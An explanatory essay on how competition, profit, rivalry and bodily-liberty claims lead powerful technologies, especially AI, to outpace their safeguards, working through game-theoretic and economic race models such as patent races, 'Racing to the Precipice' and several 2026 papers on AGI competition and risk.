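# Why competition and profit push powerful technologies ahead of their safeguards

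## The four pressures and why safeguards fall behind

In a technology race, several developers seek the same advance, and the first to reach it gains a large extra reward. Drug companies race for patents, and governments have raced for weapons. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study these races because a powerful technology often comes into use before its safeguards, meaning the safety research, testing, laws, oversight bodies and social adaptation that limit its harm. Greed explains some of this, but developers may all speed up even when they would all prefer a slower pace.

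The standard everyday example comes from ice hockey. The economist Thomas Schelling began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a Newsweek report from 1969, when many professionals still played without helmets and one of them had just suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. Some players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't wear one because "the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret ballots.

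In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI), and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In theory, each company could have slowed down alone at any time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China.

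An AI company that skips a precaution may endanger its rivals and everyone else, unlike a hockey player who skips the helmet and risks only his own head, and this makes the problem worse. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. The companies in the model sometimes keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. If a rival causes a catastrophe, they suffer it whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win.

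### Prizes, first movers and externalities

The prize in a race is the extra profit, power or standing that goes to whoever finishes first. When two companies develop the same pill, the prize is the patent, which lets the company that finishes a week earlier charge a monopoly price for years. The other company gets little for its work.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from arriving before rivals. The first messaging app a group of friends installs has one, because nobody wants to switch to an app their friends don't use. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) suggest in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the first to develop AGI could gain new markets, influence over standards, geopolitical leverage and military advantage.

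Safeguards take many forms. Those for cars include crash tests, driving licences, speed limits and the habit of looking before crossing the road, and the manufacturer supplies only a few of them.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who causes it, and so doesn't figure in that person's decisions. Smoke from a bonfire that dirties a neighbour's washing is a small example. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) gives the larger example of a polluter who counts the costs of production but ignores other people's health care bills, and therefore produces too much. Research is an example of a benefit. It adds to knowledge that others can use without paying, so companies do too little of it.

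### How the four pressures work

Four pressures recur in explanations of why technologies outrun their safeguards: the desire for gain, rivalry, the size of the profits at stake, and the claim that people may modify their own bodies as they choose. People tend to conflate these pressures in conversation, but each works quite differently, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The wish for gain does not depend on competition. A monopolist can be as greedy as anyone without racing, because no one will take its market if it spends a year finishing its tests. It may still hurry, since money now is worth more to it than money later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this impatience from two other reasons for speed: the danger that each laboratory's work imposes on others, and the contest for the prize, which is the only one of the three that strictly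 requires a rival.

Rivalry makes each competitor's best speed depend on how fast the others go. Even a government with no interest in profit may speed up because it fears what a hostile state would do with the technology. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify this fear as central to the case for an American race against China. Proponents of the race expect AGI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else, and they do not want an authoritarian government to have it.

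The market determines how large the profits could be, regardless of anyone's character. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, though these cover the whole economy and are little guide to what any one company would earn. The larger the potential profits, the more a company loses by coming second. Expected profits also attract money before the product exists, which a company can spend on computers, staff and lobbying against rules that would slow it down.

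The claim to bodily liberty differs from the other pressures because under it regulators have no authority to intervene, whereas the others make people want to go faster. It is usually called morphological freedom, the claimed right to modify one's own body as one wishes or to refuse modification. It matters most for enhancement, the use of drugs, genes or devices to raise a human capacity beyond the normal range. The bioethicists Françoise Baylis and Jason Scott Robert argued in 2004 that genetic enhancement is inevitable. The liberty claim alone does not imply that, since people could have the right to buy an implant that nobody makes.

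These pressures often strengthen one another. Large profits draw in more competitors, and with more competitors, a company loses more by delaying. Companies can also appeal to one pressure to serve another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI opposed certain rules on copyrighted material by saying they would damage American prospects in the race with China. In enhancement, a company that sells a memory drug gains when the law leaves buyers free to take it, and students may want it more once their classmates do.

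The four pressures can also conflict. Profit sometimes favours caution, because a company that causes a disaster loses customers. Rivalry can undermine a right to refuse modification, since workers whose colleagues all take the drug may be at a disadvantage if they refuse it. A helmet requirement solves the hockey players' problem because it binds every competitor at once. It would not make a monopolist less greedy, and a strict believer in bodily liberty would object to it even if it worked.

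### Why safeguards take longer

A developer can release a product once it works. A legislature that wants to restrict the product usually needs evidence of harm, and much of that evidence appears only after people have started using it. Testing before release is of limited help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests fail to capture the risks of AI in new settings and on novel tasks, and a team that finds no danger has not shown that the danger is low. Before release, there is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

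People also have to agree on safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democratic legislation, which ideally involves wide public deliberation, takes time, and that institutions and customs also adjust slowly. A race shortens the time available and gives developers a reason to keep their work secret, which leaves the public with less information to deliberate on. Agreement is harder across borders. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that this is hard where no sovereign state can impose the rule. A United Nations panel found in mid-2026 that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

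Someone also has to pay for safeguards, and many of them are what economists call public goods. Nobody can keep others from benefiting from them, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million. The test would save them $20 million in total, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. Helbling explains that private suppliers may not provide such goods at all, and that governments often finance them through taxes, which brings back the problem of agreement. The argument applies most strongly to shared research and to disasters whose victims are mostly other people. It does not cover safeguards that a company can charge extra for, such as better brakes on a car.

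Proponents of racing reply that a slower industry might also mean slower safety work, because safety researchers learn more from powerful AI systems than from weak ones, and the systems themselves may help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true of technical research, but they answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Better AI also does little to speed up a treaty between the United States and China. Their answer is persuasive about laws and institutions but less so about technical research, because AI might speed up the safety work by more than the race shortens the time for it.

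### A race in a two-by-two table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing, which they later reject, as a game between two players, A and B, who each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff first and B's second. Only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
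| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and each gets 2.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. It is the only one in this game, because from 3, 3 either player could move up to 4 by racing, and from 4, 0 the player with nothing could move up to 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer 3, 3 to the 2, 2 they end up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting (here, racing) alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S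 for cooperating alone. The table meets this condition, since 4 > 3 > 2 > 0.

If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because haste endangers the winner too, joint restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium. A player whose rival holds back now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Joint racing remains an equilibrium, since a player who holds back alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each player wants to hold back if the other will, but it is hard to be sure the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the international race to superintelligence has this form.

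Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a smaller change. They doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser, so they reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. They also reduce the payoff for joint racing to 1, because of the danger. Racing and restraint then do equally well if the rival holds back, but racing still does better if the rival races. Since neither side has a positive reason to trust the other, a nervous player would still race.

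Abraham and colleagues derive the point at which the game changes. Let A be the payoff to the country that gets AGI first and B the payoff to the other. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

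The left side is the expected gain from accelerating alone. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, it equals 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 3, it is still an equilibrium for both to accelerate, but it is also an equilibrium for both to hold back.

The dilemma also disappears if both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint, though both still race. This game is called Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game whose single rounds have this form, paying each player 2 if both play unsafe and 1 if both play safe. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent, safe play is better for both, and the dilemma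 returns.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Racing is an equilibrium in all of these games, so an observer who sees two companies racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are in. The remedies, however, differ. In a stag hunt, reliable information about the rival may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, unless the players meet repeatedly and can punish each other later.

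Abraham and colleagues assume two identical countries that know each other's payoffs, choose at the same moment and are certain that one of them will build AGI. They acknowledge that the result could change if the countries were unequal, had private information or could gain an advantage by arriving second. Their model also cannot determine whether the real value of c is 1 or 3.

Philosophers can use argument to test whether a right to modify one's body follows from more basic principles and whether it has exceptions, but not to measure how much belief in that right has shaped any law.

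Researchers can isolate a cause in an experiment because they set the payoffs. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. The mathematician John Nash replied that this did not make defection irrational in a game played only once. His caution still applies when people use repeated laboratory games to draw conclusions about a technology that may arrive only once. Laboratory stakes are also far smaller than those facing a company or a government.

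Observation deals with the real actors, but their motives are hard to separate. Hockey players gave vanity, ridicule and lost efficiency as reasons for not wearing helmets. What people say can also differ from what they do. After seeing his injured teammate, Don Awrey of the Boston Bruins said he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. Public appeals for AI regulation should be interpreted with the same care. Bueno de Mesquita observes that a company may support common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to match its rivals, so its support is not necessarily a sign of public spirit.

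Historical cases have real stakes and complete outcomes, but there are only a few of them, and each has many causes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Cold War as proof that geopolitical rivals can cooperate. They also call AI a moving target in a way nuclear weapons were not, because better algorithms and hardware keep changing what a given amount of computing can do.

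## Models in which a competitor gains speed by cutting safety

A player in a two-by-two game can race or hold back, but the game does not specify how a player speeds up. A real competitor can do so by spending more money, such as on additional researchers, or by cutting safety, such as by running fewer tests. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists developed the theory of races in which competitors speed up by spending more, and part of it also applies to races in which they cut safety.

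### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered n identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm pays a sum x at the start. The payment buys it a chance h(x) of making the discovery in each unit of time, much as a bundle of tickets buys a chance in a weekly draw that goes on until somebody wins. Write a for the combined chance of the firm's rivals, r for the interest rate, and V for the yearly income that the winner keeps for ever, which is worth V/r on the day of the discovery. The firm's expected profit is

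(V/r) × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x.

If r were close to zero, the fraction would be the firm's share of all the tickets. A positive r shrinks the fraction, because a prize that arrives later is worth less.

A firm raises x until one more dollar of spending adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Part of that dollar comes from its rivals' expected winnings, because a firm that improves its own chance also raises a for every other firm. The firm ignores this externality and so spends too much. If Π is expected profit, each firm stops where ∂Π/∂x = 0. Firms maximising their combined profit would stop where ∂Π/∂x + (n − 1)h′(x)∂Π/∂a = 0. The added term is the effect on the other n − 1 firms' profits, which is negative, so they would stop at a smaller x.

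*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives a numerical example of this type of race. Two firms compete for a prize of 0.23, the loser gets nothing, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Each firm spends enough to have a 0.1667 chance of discovery per year, although a chance of 0.0853 would maximise their combined profit. The race lasts three years on average, instead of almost six at the lower spending, and the firms lose about 12 per cent of the combined profit they could have made.

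The result that firms invest too much depends on the loser getting nothing. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm would rather the other paid for it. The race then becomes too slow, with a yearly chance of invention of 0.0726, when 0.1290 would be best for the pair. "Too much" is also measured by the firms' own interests, and a race that wastes their money may still be too slow for their customers. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 per cent to society but only 25 per cent to the innovator.

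Economists disagreed about what additional rivals do. In Loury's model each firm spends less as more firms enter, because it is less likely to win, though the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in their reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the firms pay. Besides an entry cost F, each firm pays x per unit of time until somebody succeeds. With V now standing for the whole value of the prize, expected profit becomes

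(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F,

and additional rivals make each firm spend more. With many rivals the race will probably end soon, so a high rate of spending commits the firm to less money in total. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their spending as time passed and also found that rivals raise effort when patents are perfect. When imitators profit too, additional rivals may lower it.

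In these models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, so no firm can build up a lead. More important here, the models leave out the possibility of disaster. The invention works and harms nobody, and the worst result of haste is wasted money.

### Adding a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that a journal published in 2016, models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, where teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 therefore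 lowers its score by 0.7 and still runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster if it wins.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

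The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 0.1, a team that drops every precaution beats even the most able team that keeps them all. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for an ability gap of only a tenth of the full range. The risk of disaster falls as μ rises, regardless of what the teams know about one another.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams in this case are in identical positions, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

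Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

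es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless, while the gain from a slightly higher score stays the same.

When each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses

s = c / (en − e + 1),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Able teams are more careful, and the ablest team wins. The winner's capability is μn/(n + 1) on average, so as long as no team reaches full safety the risk is

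1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

When everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two ablest teams matters. Let s be the leader's safety. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety at least Δ lower, which gives it s − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that much, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so for μ up to e the risk is

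1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

For larger μ the formula gains the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ), which corrects for races in which the leader already has full safety. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
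| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### Why knowledge raises the risk

Two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capability both choose a safety of 0.5. Once each team learns its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 drops to 0.1, because it will probably lose and its carelessness will probably do no harm. A team with the highest possible capability, 1, still chooses 0.5. The knowledge therefore makes weak teams less careful and no team more careful. On average, the winner has a capability of two-thirds and a safety of one-third.

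A team that knows its lead is small will cut precautions to stay ahead, however capable it is. Two teams with capabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 would each choose a safety level of almost 0.5 if they knew only their own capability. If they also know each other's, the leader chooses 0.05.

Public knowledge can also reduce risk when enmity is lower. At e = 0.5, with two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 0.42 with public knowledge and 0.56 with private knowledge. With public knowledge, a runner-up that sees a capability gap of 0.5 or more gives up, and the leader takes every precaution. This happens in a quarter of races. With private knowledge, a leader cannot tell when it is that far ahead, and its safety never exceeds two-thirds.

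Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also note that their advice conflicts with itself, since secrecy lowers risk in some races but makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

Adding a team always raises the risk under no knowledge or public knowledge, unless the risk is zero, but under private knowledge it can lower the risk if μ is large enough. When e = 1 and μ = 10, for example, the risk under private knowledge falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only teams of low capability cut safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Under public knowledge, with the same values, the risk rises from about 10 per cent to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams tend to be close in capability.

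This is a poor argument for encouraging more competitors. At e = 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.3, and at that value the risk with two teams is already down to 2.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who split up a team for this reason would have to make sure the halves did not remember each other's capabilities. The number of firms has different effects in the economic models of 2026, in which profits depend on it.

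### Luck, and the losers' mistakes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot revise it. The paper suggests that real teams could reach the equilibrium by cutting safety a little at a time in response to one another. To do that, they would need to see one another's precautions, and they would then probably learn about one another's capabilities too. This gradual decline therefore fits the case where capabilities are public knowledge much better than the case where they are unknown. Real laboratories might also become more careful as they neared the end of the race and the danger became easier to see.

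The model also leaves no room for luck, since the team with the higher score wins even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states. In their model, a state whose score is higher by a lead L wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mL)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each competitor has an even chance of winning. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 73 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

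The case for secrecy is weaker when luck plays a larger part in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the risk for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower, meaning that luck mattered more. With more luck, careless laggards win more often, which adds risk, but each state gains less by cutting corners, which reduces it. When both states can see that they are close, they respond strongly to the smaller gain and quickly become more careful. A state that cannot see how close its rival is responds much more slowly. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of luck.

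Even without luck, secrecy makes little difference at these values, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 0.49 whether knowledge is private or public. Secrecy helps only in races decisive and hostile enough that competitors would accept a large risk for a small lead.

Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what they have to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could predict the remaining work much better, and the United States was spending heavily. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity regardless of m.

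Another of their historical examples fits the model less well. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the small Soviet arsenal might have prevented this. But the Americans kept building after they learned that they were far ahead. By 1961 they knew that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. The case does not refute the model, because building more missiles differs from inventing the first one, but it gives the model little support.

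Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a laboratory that loses the race to build a powerful AI might still have an AI capable of causing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore modeled overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, and found that risk rises as the loser's weight increases. Losers tend to be less capable, and less capable states take less care over safety. Each state also bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has a reason to leave safety to the other.

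The effect can be large. Suppose two fully hostile teams know nothing, with μ = 1 and no luck. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to safety, each team's chosen safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent, so the original model understates the risk.

### Races in which states can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, replaced the single choice with a series of choices. Two states acquire knowledge by chance, moving from level 1 to level 3. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. In each period, a state may wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level 2, it may also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff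 by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

In this model, a small risk of disaster keeps two evenly matched states from deploying a weaker version of the technology only if that version is very unlikely to work. Suppose both states plan to wait for mastery. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. Let p be the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race, and d the chance that it does so by causing a disaster. Deploying reduces a state's expected loss by pe/2 but adds d, so the state prefers to wait only if pe is no greater than 2d. If e is 0.5 and d is 1 per cent, it waits only when p is 4 per cent or less.

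The danger can be greater when one competitor is far behind than when the two are close. A laggard at level 1 can deploy only a crude version that it barely understands. If it hates losing and that version has a fair chance of success, it gambles and deploys it. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance at a lower risk. When enmity is moderate or the crude version is too weak, the laggard waits instead, and the danger rises if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, because the runner-up has no second chance and the leader can adjust its own safety to keep the runner-up from gambling.

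Stafford and colleagues obtained similar results with three states, and also when they removed the perfectly safe third level. Where the model had several equilibria, they reported the safest, so their figures apply to rivals who coordinate on the most cautious outcome. They also fixed the speed of research, so neither state can fall behind by spending more on safety research. The disadvantage of caution in their model comes from waiting or from choosing a weaker version. Their model leaves out hidden capabilities, which also change the reasoning in races that unfold over time.

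### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the version one step below a state's best carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Neither state deploys its best version before mastery if doing so carries a risk above about 20 per cent. If research reduces that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their best version at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may speed up enough to cancel the safety benefit.

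A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model, which their paper does not make, produces the same effect. In the original model, a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose research reduces that risk to 80 per cent and reduces the risk at every other level of safety in the same proportion. If two fully hostile teams know nothing about either team's capability and μ = 1, each lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, because doing so is now less dangerous but improves its chance of winning as much as before. The risk of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. It falls below the original 50 per cent only if research brings the risk from a winner with no precautions below 50 per cent.

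Other kinds of progress have different effects in the same model. If research halves the points needed for each unit of safety, both teams choose full safety and the risk falls to zero, because this is equivalent to doubling μ. If the first 0.3 units of safety instead require no points and the rest require as many as before, the risk stays the same. The teams still choose 0.5 and use the points they have saved to go faster. Some safety work does not slow a team down, and some is even profitable. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that safety always reduces speed is therefore too strong, but dropping it does not necessarily make their race safer.

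The effect of safety research therefore depends on whether it makes additional caution easier, as a faster way of testing an AI system does, or only makes haste less dangerous. If a filter catches some of the harm done by an untested system, for example, a developer may respond by testing less.

Stafford and colleagues apply their result to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They note that major military powers had held back from deploying fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and that a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results with a rival power until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. This advice applies only while the rivals are holding back. If they are bitter enemies who would deploy their most powerful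 version anyway, every improvement in its safety reduces the risk, so withholding one would do harm.

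## Models of profit, market structure and shared danger

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model compete for a prize, but they have no budgets, customers or products. Real AI companies have limited money, staff and computing power, and what each can earn depends on its rivals. Three economics papers from 2026 add these features. All three find that competing companies can move faster than they would choose to together, but they suggest different remedies.

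### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

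A simpler model shows why. Suppose equal firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the fraction of the winner's resources spent on speed. A firm that spends 10 per cent more on speed raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points if there are two firms, and by 1.1 points if there are eight. With eight firms, the gain is less than half as large, but the firm is only a quarter as likely to win, and its cuts to safety can cause a catastrophe only if it wins. A firm with more rivals therefore gains more from cutting safety, relative to the risk it adds.

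The table below shows the equilibrium of this simple race when the prize is worth 2 and every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and the firms together would reach AGI in two years on average if they put all their resources into speed. In the last column, every firm has twice the resources.

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk with doubled resources |
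|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.9% | 0.44 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.9% | −0.20 | 36.3% |

Each of the eight firms has a one-in-eight chance of a prize worth 2, and the AI is safe 64 per cent of the time, so each firm's expected gain is 0.16 and its expected loss from a catastrophe is 0.36. All eight would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out would still face nearly the same danger from the other seven.

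Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though they expect it to make them worse off. In the simple race, this size is four firms. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses similar reasoning to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI even though they acknowledge that it could lead to a global catastrophe.

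Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises risk when it is above. Two firms that expect to gain from AGI spend partly on speed because they are impatient. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so the firms put a larger share into safety. Eight firms that expect to lose from AGI have a slight reason to delay it. Extra resources bring AGI soon whatever any one firm does, which weakens that reason, so the firms shift towards speed. In the simple race these changes are small, about one percentage point for two firms and less than half a point for eight.

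### Why a third competitor can also reduce risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each company chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any company exceeds an unknown limit, all of them suffer a catastrophe. The company with the loosest restrictions therefore determines the risk for everyone. A company that is stricter than its rivals gives up power without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all companies choose the same level of restriction.

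A company that goes beyond that level bears the full danger to itself, however many rivals it has. What it can gain shrinks as rivals are added, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat all of them. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)).

Here N is the number of companies, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 per cent with two companies and 4.5 per cent with five. With α = 30, it is 42 per cent with two and 32 per cent with five. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. Polborn shows that the risk is highest with two companies, as long as no company values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. A much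 worse equilibrium also always exists, in which every company drops all restrictions because the others have.

Which result applies depends on whose carelessness matters. If the first company to reach AGI ends the race, only the winner's safety counts, as in the simple race above. If several companies' systems stay in use and any one of them could cause a disaster, Polborn's assumption fits better. A government considering a merger of three AI companies into two would need to know which situation it faced.

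### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study how two firms choose when to release products that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and an unsafe product does harm once before the firm withdraws it. A firm that releases early keeps more than half the market against a rival that releases later.

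Suppose each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A sole seller earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays 1 in liability for an unsafe one. An early release therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Testing finds every fault, and an early seller keeps 80 per cent of the market. If the two products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, the firms' expected profits over the two periods are as follows, with A's first.

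| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.090, 0.260 |
| **A releases early** | 0.260, 0.090 | 0.175, 0.175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms release early and get 0.175 instead of 0.225.

The temptation comes from the head start, which matters only if both products turn out to be safe and the firms have to share the market. If the chance of that is P, later profits have weight δ and the early seller keeps a share k, the head start is worth

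δP(k − ½).

With identical technologies, P is 0.45, so the head start is worth 0.135, more than the loss of 0.10. If the products' risks are independent, P falls to about 0.20 and the head start is worth 0.061, less than the loss. A firm with a safe product will then often have the whole market whether or not it came first, because its rival's product has failed.

Independence does not remove the danger entirely. Two firms that release together share the first-period loss, so each loses only 0.05 and releasing early is still worthwhile. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm waits only if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release early a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". They think similarity is common in AI because developers build many systems from a few underlying models.

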